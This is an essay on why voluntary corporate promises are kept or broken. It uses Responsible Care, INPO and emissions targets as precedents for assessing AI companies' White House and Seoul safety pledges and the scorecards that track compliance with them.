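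Klein and Leffler found that competition can make this threat ineffective. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest firm may earn no more than it could in another business, so it loses nothing when customers leave. Firms then cheat, customers expect them to, and nobody will pay for more than the lowest quality. A promise is credible only if customers pay a premium, meaning a price far enough above the costs the firm could recover by leaving the market. The firm then keeps its word so that it can keep collecting the premium.

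Suppose a firm earns an extra income of p each year because people trust it, and could make a one-off gain of G by breaking a promise. It values one dollar of next year's income at d dollars today, where d, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. If breaking the promise destroys trust in the firm from next year onwards, the firm's total loss, valued today, is S = dp + d²p + d³p + …, continuing forever. The terms after the first add up to dS, so S = dp + dS, which gives S = dp / (1 − d).

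Klein and Leffler assume that all customers learn of any cheating. If there is only a chance q that the breach comes to light, the expected loss is q times as large, and the firm keeps its promise when

q × d × p / (1 − d) ≥ G.

When q is 1, this is Klein and Leffler's own condition. They mention the complication in a footnote, saying that the premium would have to be higher if customers communicated imperfectly or forgot, or if new, uninformed customers kept arriving. The formula is still crude because it assumes that a breach is discovered within a year or never, and that discovery ends all the income that depends on trust.

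The figures in this table are invented. In each row p is 100 and d is 0.9, so the income at stake is worth 900 today.

| Chance of detection (q) | Gain from the breach (G) | Expected loss | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 300 | 450 | Firm keeps the promise |
| 0.2 | 300 | 180 | Firm breaks the promise |
| 0.5 | 600 | 450 | Firm breaks the promise |

The last row could describe a race in which the first firm to launch a product takes most of the market, and waiting for a safety test costs twice as much as before. The firm's reputation is unchanged and outsiders watch it just as closely, but it now breaks a promise it would have kept. For the firm to keep the promise, the chance of detection would have to rise to two thirds.

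A race can also lower d, because a firm that may not survive the next few years has less reason to care about income in those years. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the income at stake is worth only 400. The expected loss at a one-in-two chance of detection is 200, so a gain of 300 is now enough for the firm to break its promise.

It's also easy to overestimate p, which should include only income that would disappear if people learned of this particular breach. People who buy a solvent don't notice the pollution from the plant that made it, and may not care, so both p and q are probably smaller for promises that protect outsiders than in Klein and Leffler's market.

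### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole American chemical industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to the industry's own polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a company could do little for its own reputation by improving its safety.

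The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Members promised to follow procedures rather than to achieve specific results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

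Outsiders could check very little of this. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association. The association's policy was to expel any firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time of King and Lenox's study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this weak enforcement, because it often limits how far an association of competitors can punish its members.

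Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Some thought that executives of lagging firms would be embarrassed in front of other chief executives, and would learn new values and better methods from the leaders. Others thought that careless firms would join for the reputation and change nothing.

King and Lenox tested these predictions using the reports on toxic releases that American factories have had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and industry would normally release, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

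Members of Responsible Care tended to be large, well-known firms, and they were dirtier than comparable firms outside the programme. From 1990 to 1996 they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for every fixed characteristic of each firm, but that test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme didn't make members improve faster than other firms, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

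The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but the improvement sped up mainly outside the programme. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed critics' attention to the firms that had not joined. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their releases more fully from the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

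Using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that the programme did reduce accidents. Careless firms may be the keenest to join, so a plain comparison of members with non-members could mislead. To correct for this, they used differences in the regulatory pressure firms faced over pollution, which affected whether a firm joined but, they assumed, did not affect accidents at its plants. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore quite uncertain, though both estimates show a reduction.

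These findings are compatible with King and Lenox's if firms respond to what other people notice, though neither study tested this explanation. An explosion is on the news the same evening, but a plant can release slightly too much solvent every day for years without anyone outside noticing. In the formula, q is close to 1 for a serious accident and much lower for routine pollution.

### What outside auditors changed

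King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", meaning people who can investigate a firm and have no stake in protecting it. The association moved some way towards this. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how the association launched mandatory certification in 2005 and required every member to complete an audit by the end of 2007. Independent, accredited firms audit each company's headquarters and facilities, and the company must renew its certificate every three years.

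If self-assessment had been the programme's main weakness, members should have begun to outperform other firms after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants with those at other chemical plants, so that a new law or technology affecting both groups would not distort the result. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

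The most likely reason is that the certificate requires a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress towards them, but does not require any particular level of emissions. A company that set itself easy goals could therefore pass even a perfectly conducted audit. Government rules also covered 13% of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002, so by the time audits began, non-members had to do most of the same things.

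A result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that certification had no effect, since emissions vary so much from year to year that a small improvement could go undetected. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, presents a more favourable picture in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), reporting that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo third-party audits. But it doesn't compare these figures with those of firms outside the programme, and King and Lenox's data show that emissions can fall for years at members and non-members alike.

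### How Responsible Care protected the industry

The programme did repair the industry's reputation, or at least limit the damage that one company's accident did to the others. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) examined 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants between 1980 and 2000. They measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations departed from their expected course in the five days after each accident.

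Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it lowered them by about 1.1%, not much less than the roughly 1.4% that the company responsible for an average accident lost over the whole period. After Responsible Care began, the loss to other companies was negligible. Barnett and King tested whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal over time and found no significant evidence that they had.

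Other companies suffered less from an accident at a member of the programme than from one at a non-member, whether or not they were members themselves. Barnett and King think openness explains this. Members gave thousands of plant tours and explained their risks to local officials, so people learned less from an accident. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, although he did not expect the industry to be safe all the time.

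This may have been done honestly. People do sometimes overestimate a danger, and showing them round a plant is a reasonable way to correct them. But members were calming their neighbours in the same years that King and Lenox found them cleaning up no faster than anyone else. King and Lenox describe an industry's reputation as a commons, a shared resource that any member can damage. Saving a fishery requires fishermen to stop overfishing, but a trade association can save a reputation by changing what people believe.

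The programme may even have weakened one of the incentives that produced it. When an accident at a competitor's plant cost every company 1.1% of its value, each had a financial reason to press the others to be careful. They had much less reason to do so once the loss became negligible.

### Nuclear operators as one another's hostages

American nuclear operators had faced a similar problem in 1979, five years before Bhopal, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In response, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman, quoted by Barnett and King, explained that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Investors seem to have agreed, because shares of electrical utilities as a group fell after the accident. When Barnett and King published their study in 2008, US regulators had still not approved a new nuclear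 power plant.

The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, also makes operators share the cost of an accident once the damage exceeds the responsible operator's own insurance. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this made operators insurers of one another, and that they realised it only after Three Mile Island. Sharing the cost gives each operator good reason to want to check the others' plants.

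INPO gives it a way to do so. No law created the institute, and the operators pay for it. According to Devanney, it inspects every American plant with teams of experienced plant operators who know where problems are likely to be. Membership is voluntary in theory, but he says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The institute also directs a national academy that brings together the training work of all the country's nuclear utilities, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

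The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, provides a further sanction. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Two disclosures in about two decades is few, but operators knew that INPO could go to the NRC if they ignored their peers' criticisms. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

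Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and the arrangement has lasted. The NRC and INPO jointly produced *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the United States submitted under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. INPO's effect is much harder to measure than Responsible Care's, because INPO inspects every American plant, which leaves no uninspected ones for comparison, and because the accident also led the government to tighten its own rules. INPO's Jeff Place, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, calls the industry's improvement over 40 years remarkable but gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit.

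People who admire INPO disagree about why it works. Devanney has a low opinion of the NRC's inspectors and attributes the results to expert peers and shared liability. King and Lenox, following Rees, emphasise the NRC's power to punish. The disagreement depends on whether operators would have acted on a critical report from their peers if nobody could have shut them down. INPO's history doesn't show whether they would have, because both the insurers and the regulator have always backed it.

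The nuclear case differs from the chemical one in every term of the formula. Inspectors who have run reactors are likely to find a breach, so q is high. An operator that loses its insurance or its licence loses the whole plant, which is a far greater loss than a slightly lower share price. The gain from a breach was also smaller, because the industry had few companies and regulation limited competition between them. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but had little reason to fear that a rival would take its customers. Nuclear operators therefore largely escaped the competition dilemma that undermines standards among charities and that AI developers also face.

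### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

INPO's members promised one another that they would run their plants safely, and they could find out if a member did not. A company with a climate target, by contrast, announces to the public that it will cut its emissions by a specific amount by a specific date. These targets are more exact than anything in Responsible Care, and it should be easy to tell when the date arrives whether the company met them.

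Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced what happened to the targets of 1,041 firms that were due to be met in 2020. They found that 88 firms missed their targets. Another 320, or 31%, had targets that disappeared, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the firms had met them.

The Finnish airline Finnair was among the firms whose targets disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's financial statements did not mention its 2020 target when that year arrived. By then, the company had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Firms often have good reasons to revise a target, such as buying another company. But a firm that replaces a target without reporting the result can announce a new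 goal without having to disclose any failure to meet the old one.

The media covered only three of the 88 firms that missed their emissions targets. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, journalists were more likely to report outcomes that firms had disclosed than to investigate independently. This gives firms a reason not to disclose bad results.

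Jiang and colleagues also found no significant change in share prices or trading volumes after firms missed their targets. Nor did they find a significant change in the tone of media coverage, environmental scores from rating agencies, or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet they found that firms received significantly better media coverage and higher environmental scores when they first announced the targets. A firm could therefore benefit from announcing a target without being measurably penalized for missing it.

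If press coverage is the only way a breach comes to light, three cases out of 88 imply a detection chance of about 3%. With the invented figures used earlier, the expected loss would be about 31, which would not deter a firm from a breach worth 300 or even 50. The 3% figure somewhat understates the chance of detection, because the information was not secret. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier version of the study, took its data from CDP, a non-profit to which companies report their emissions, so an investor who cared enough could have checked.

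Investors may also have known about the failures and thought them unimportant. A firm that aimed to cut its emissions by 20% and managed 18% has technically failed, but few investors would sell their shares over it. With only 88 firms in the sample, the tests could also have missed a modest penalty. Neither possibility explains why so many targets disappeared before anyone could judge them. Publishing a number and a deadline was not enough to make these firms explain their results, because no one was specifically responsible for asking what had happened.

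### Moral capital as insurance

A firm that breaks a promise risks its good name, but a good name may also protect it. In *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth* (2005), the management scholar Paul Godfrey argued that a firm's good deeds build up moral capital, which protects it like insurance when something goes wrong.

Godfrey draws on criminal law, which punishes a deliberate killing more severely than an accidental one. When a firm causes harm, people seldom have direct evidence of whether it was malicious, careless or unlucky, so they judge it by its record. A firm with a history of generosity is more likely to get the benefit of the doubt, so its customers, employees and neighbours punish it less. George Washington's contemporaries treated his broken vow in much the same way. Godfrey added that the good deeds have to seem sincere, since people who suspect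 a firm of trying to buy their approval may think worse of it.

King and Lenox also describe Responsible Care as a form of insurance, though a less admirable one. A firm that has an accident can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice and cared about the environment. This works only while outsiders can't tell careful members from careless ones. The insurance Godfrey describes would still protect a firm that had behaved well, even if outsiders inspected it more closely.

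Godfrey, Craig Merrill and Jared Hansen tested the idea in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (2009) by studying how share prices responded to 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies. Companies that had supported charities or otherwise helped society at large lost less value than others. Treating customers and other business partners well gave no such protection, perhaps because people saw it as ordinary self-interest.

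There is also evidence of the opposite effect. In *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006), Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild examined recalls of defective cars in the United States and found that carmakers with better reputations for quality suffered more in the market when they recalled a car. Buyers had expected more of them. However, a reputation for quality is different from a reputation for virtue, and buyers who are disappointed with a good car don't necessarily think the carmaker is hypocritical.

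*Reputation and Corporate Social Responsibility Aberrations, Trends, and Hypocrisy* (2011), by Jay Janney and Steve Gove, partly reconciles these findings. Janney and Gove studied companies that had backdated stock options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower so that the executives who held them made more money. Investors were more lenient towards companies with a good general reputation for social responsibility, but harsher towards those with a reputation for good corporate governance, which the scandal called into question. By that reasoning, an AI developer known for its charitable work might get some sympathy after a safety failure, while one known for its caution would get less than an ordinary competitor.

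Which effect is stronger matters a great deal for accountability. In the first row of the table, the firm keeps its promise because breaking it would gain 300 but lead to an expected loss of 450. If moral capital halves the damage from discovery, the expected loss falls to 225, and the firm does better by breaking the promise. If people instead punish a hypocrite 50% more heavily, because they stop believing its other promises too, the expected loss rises to 675. That would be enough to make the firm keep its word even in the race, where the breach is worth 600.

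A drawback of the penalty for hypocrisy is that a firm can avoid it by promising less. The firms with emissions targets apparently had little reason to do so, since announcing a target brought them praise and Jiang and colleagues detected no penalty for missing it.

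## The White House and Seoul pledges

AI developers made the White House and Seoul pledges, two of their best-known sets of promises, to governments, whereas companies announced their emissions targets to the public. Government officials can question developers and threaten legislation if the answers are unsatisfactory, so a promise to a government should be more dependable than a promise to the public.

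### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023, leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met President Biden and agreed to eight commitments:

1. Test models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make a model behave dangerously.
2. Share information about risks with governments and with one another.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft.
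4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways of identifying sound and images made with AI.
6. Publish reports on models' capabilities, limitations and risks.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. The first seven companies' commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

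The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023) gave them some credit for the detail of their promises, but pointed out that the agreement contained no timetable, no audits and no consequences for a company that fell short, and that it let companies decide whether to consult civil society. The Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities".

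Government backing had an advantage over a private agreement because it could reduce concerns about antitrust law, which had made it hard for the chemical industry's association to discipline its members. Some researchers worried that antitrust law would also stop AI companies from cooperating on safety. According to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the White House's endorsement of information sharing may have eased that worry. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.

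### Sixteen signatures at Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The group was wider than the one the White House had assembled and included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

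The Seoul promises were also more specific. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds in that framework. Anyone can check the first promise because it has a deadline and a public result. The second is much harder to check because the company sets the thresholds and does most of the measuring.

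The signatories promised to be accountable, mainly by assigning responsibilities and resources inside their own organisations. They also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit justified. The commitments gave governments no power to inspect or fine the signatories.

### Thirty indicators and sixteen companies

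Nobody in government published a systematic account of whether the companies had kept the White House commitments, but four researchers at American universities did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge, and scored all 16 signatories on each one.

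A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 of them, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had released by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They thought this was fairer because each company controlled its own score through what it chose to publish.

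The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies had reported their models' capabilities, which they would surely have done anyway to attract customers. None had met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

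Vague wording in the commitments made some of the scores rather generous. Companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for example, and Meta got the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step and subtracted nothing for contradictory behaviour. In other places they were stricter than the companies. Salesforce counted its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, towards the fourth commitment, but they gave it no credit because the company had not said that the programme covered its AI systems.

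The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The mutual model may explain some of this gap, since the Forum publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help members comply with voluntary commitments. Company size may also explain it, since Forum members are among the largest developers and the White House wrote the commitments with such companies in mind. Membership itself earned most of them the point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, but one point in 30 explains little of the gap.

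The scores don't show how much the pledges changed companies' behaviour. A company could have met most of the indicators before it signed, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the business practices of the first seven signatories were a better match for the commitments. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, explaining what they did because of it.

### Scoring the promise to protect model weights

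The companies did worst on their promise to secure model weights. A thief who copies a powerful model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so this promise matters for most of the others. The rubric's three indicators for it are whether a company keeps its weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats (employees who might steal or leak the weights), and gives access only to people whose jobs require it.

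| Indicator | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic | Google | Amazon | Other 11 companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure environment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Insider-threat programme | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access limited by job | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 67% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

OpenAI and Microsoft both described a secure research environment and a system for controlling access, so each got two points out of three. Anthropic was the only one of the five to mention an insider-risk programme. Three companies scored 67%, two scored 33% and eleven scored zero, for an average of 17%.

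The published paper also contains a figure of 23% for this commitment. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The text lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero, but the tables in Wang and colleagues' longer version give it all three points, which would raise the average to exactly 23%. The discrepancy doesn't affect anything important, but one company can considerably shift an average of 16 companies.

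Wang and colleagues say that a zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it published nothing sufficient, so these zeros do not prove that eleven companies left their weights unprotected. Anthropic scored 0 on limiting access, but it seems unlikely that a company with an insider-risk programme lets any employee copy its most valuable asset. More probably, its publications did not contain the sentence that the scorers needed. The companies had never promised to publish evidence, except under the sixth commitment, on public reporting.

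A company can also have good reason to stay silent here, because a detailed description of its security system would help anyone who wants to break into it. But every indicator was met by at least one company without obvious harm, so others could probably have said more. Some of the zeros may also reflect having few weights to protect, since several signatories hardly develop models of their own.

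Scores can also overstate compliance. Watermarking had the highest average of the eight commitments, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks. A company that describes good security practices also gets the point whether or not its employees follow them. Checking whether they do would require on-site inspections, like those the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations conducts at American reactors.

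### The Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework leaves less room for this kind of doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google published one a few days before the Seoul summit, so they had little left to do but update them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. That timing suggests the deadline had some effect, since a company acting entirely on its own schedule would have been unlikely to finish in those days.

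xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a document marked as a draft. It applied to future models that the company was not yet developing, and said little about how xAI would choose or carry out safeguards. xAI said it would produce a revised version within three months. May came and went without one, and the company published its fuller framework only in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline. Whether the draft fulfilled the original promise depends on how much a framework has to contain, which the signatories had left largely to each company.

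The signatories Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. No government penalized either company, and the Seoul commitments gave no government the power to do so.

A company can also satisfy the promise by publishing a framework that achieves little. The institute's reviewers gave xAI's framework a D. They found some useful thresholds in it, but no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and nobody with clear authority to make that decision. Similarly, a company could earn Responsible Care's certificate no matter how easy its goals were.

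### Google's missing safety reports

The White House signatories had promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety tests they had carried out. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report. Within days it made the model available to free users of its chatbot. In early April, Google had also not yet published a report for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already on general release. It published a short model card, a document that summarises a model's abilities and safety tests, for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's release, and a longer technical report later.

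Google replied that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release, meant to collect feedback before the model became generally available, and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. In August 2025, 60 members of the British Parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was fulfilling them, and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

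The text of the pledge partly supports Google's defence. The companies never agreed on a deadline for publishing a report after a release, an omission Morar and Trivedi had criticised within a week of the White House meeting. Nor did they say whether a publicly available experiment counts as a release. But the critics are more persuasive about the purpose of the promise. A dangerous model can do harm from the day people can use it, whatever the company calls it. If the report appears three weeks later, outsiders can judge the decision to release the model but can no longer influence it. The experimental label also could not explain the missing report on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not experimental.

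Outsiders noticed the missing report much faster than anyone noticed the missed emissions targets, because a missing document is easy to spot when a product is being widely discussed. In the reputation formula, q, the chance of detection, was close to 1. The penalty was some bad publicity, and Google kept the model on sale throughout. Criticism may have sped up the report, but it is hard to say by how much, because Google had said it would publish one anyway.

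### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

On 7 July 2026, the American public radio station WBUR reported that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. Its report, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), covered the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which first appeared in 2024.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each covering only the areas they knew about. The experts judged against absolute standards and could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the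 area grades for each company.

| Company | Pledges signed | Grade in December 2025 | Grade in July 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | White House, Seoul | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | White House, Seoul | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | White House, Seoul | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | White House, Seoul | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
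| Z.ai | Seoul | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Neither | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | Seoul | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | Neither | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Seoul | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

The four companies that signed both pledges also have the four highest scores, but signing can't fully explain the ranking, because Mistral signed at Seoul and finished below DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which were not among the original signatories of either document. Small changes in grade don't mean much. OpenAI fell 0.02 short of keeping its C+, which begins at 2.3 on the institute's scale, and xAI fell 0.05 short of a passing grade.

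According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's change was the most conspicuous, and one reviewer thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another criticised OpenAI's framework for letting the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.

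These changes bear on the Seoul commitments, in which each of the four companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Going ahead because a rival already has is hard to reconcile with that promise, but a company may still be able to claim compliance because it wrote the thresholds and can rewrite them. One reviewer summarised the logic of the new frameworks as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". A company would want such a clause because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers without making the world any safer. Having 16 companies sign the same promise was supposed to solve this problem, but it could have worked only if each had been confident that the others would keep the promise or suffer for breaking it.

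The reviewers also found weaknesses in how companies tested their models. None had run a trial with people to measure how much its current flagship model would help someone cause harm. Almost none had obtained an independent review of its safety tests, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI said outside testing of its model finished only after the company had used the model widely. This is compatible with a promise to test before public release, but it leaves the risks of internal use largely unexamined.

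### How far to trust the scorecards

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several members of its panel share its concerns. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said in the press release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". These views don't make the evidence wrong, and the institute published most of it so that others could check. The grades are more open to dispute, because they depend on how the panel weighed the evidence.

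Companies also score higher on some of the indicators for agreeing or cooperating with the institute. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reasonably refuse to sign that statement and still keep every promise it made at Seoul. These are two of the ten indicators for information sharing, so they are unlikely to explain the failing grades by themselves.

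Mistral objected to the whole approach, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers decide how to adapt the models and which safeguards to build in. This is partly fair, because a developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor every use of them. But Mistral should still have written the safety framework it promised, as Meta did while releasing its own model weights.

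Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relied mostly on what companies chose to publish. It acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims, assumes official reports are truthful, and often cannot tell bad practice from poor disclosure. It did not try to assess how much companies spend on protecting their weights, because they rarely reveal it. Weight protection was the promise that had received the lowest score, and more than a year after Wang and colleagues' cut-off, outsiders could still check little of what companies did to keep it.

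Several other scorecards cover some of the same ground:

- SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026.
- AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, tracked how companies were working to avoid catastrophe, but it had not been updated since September 2025 when the index came out.
- The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford, has scored developers on 100 indicators of how open they are about the resources behind their models, the models themselves and their use.

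These scorecards are not entirely independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the underlying evidence, and it used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. The scorecards can also measure different things. OpenAI got 83% from Wang and colleagues and a C from the institute's panel. The two results cover different years, but a company could earn both at the same time, because the first measures whether there is some public evidence of each promised action and the second rates how good the company's safety practices are. A company that made modest promises can keep most of them and still be unsafe.

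### Governments as representatives

On the representative model, governments accepted these promises on behalf of their publics, and elected officials can call a company to account. This happened to some extent when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to their models to assess the risks. Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies a point for sharing information with government, and officials may have learned things from them that no public scorecard could include.

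However, the arrangement depended on a particular government's interest. About 16 months after the first companies signed the White House commitments, American voters replaced the administration that had obtained them. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI when he took office in January 2025. The companies' commitments remained in force on paper, but the officials who had promised to keep reminding the companies of them were gone. This is awkward for the representative model, because elections are supposed to make representatives accountable, and this one removed the officials who held developers to account while leaving the developers in place. A law would have stayed in force unless Congress repealed it.

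The Seoul commitments gave the British and South Korean governments no authority to demand documents or punish a breach, and nine of the 16 signatories were American companies. The 60 British parliamentarians who wrote to Google gained little from their office. Like any campaign group, they sent a letter and hoped newspapers would report it.

Governments may also have had reasons not to press the companies. Officials who had announced the pledges as an achievement would have embarrassed themselves by publicising a breach, and most governments want AI companies to invest in their countries. There is no direct evidence that these reasons influenced anyone, but Grant and Keohane's two views of accountability give reason to expect it, because the people exposed to the risk had not chosen these officials to enforce a private promise and could not see whether they were trying.

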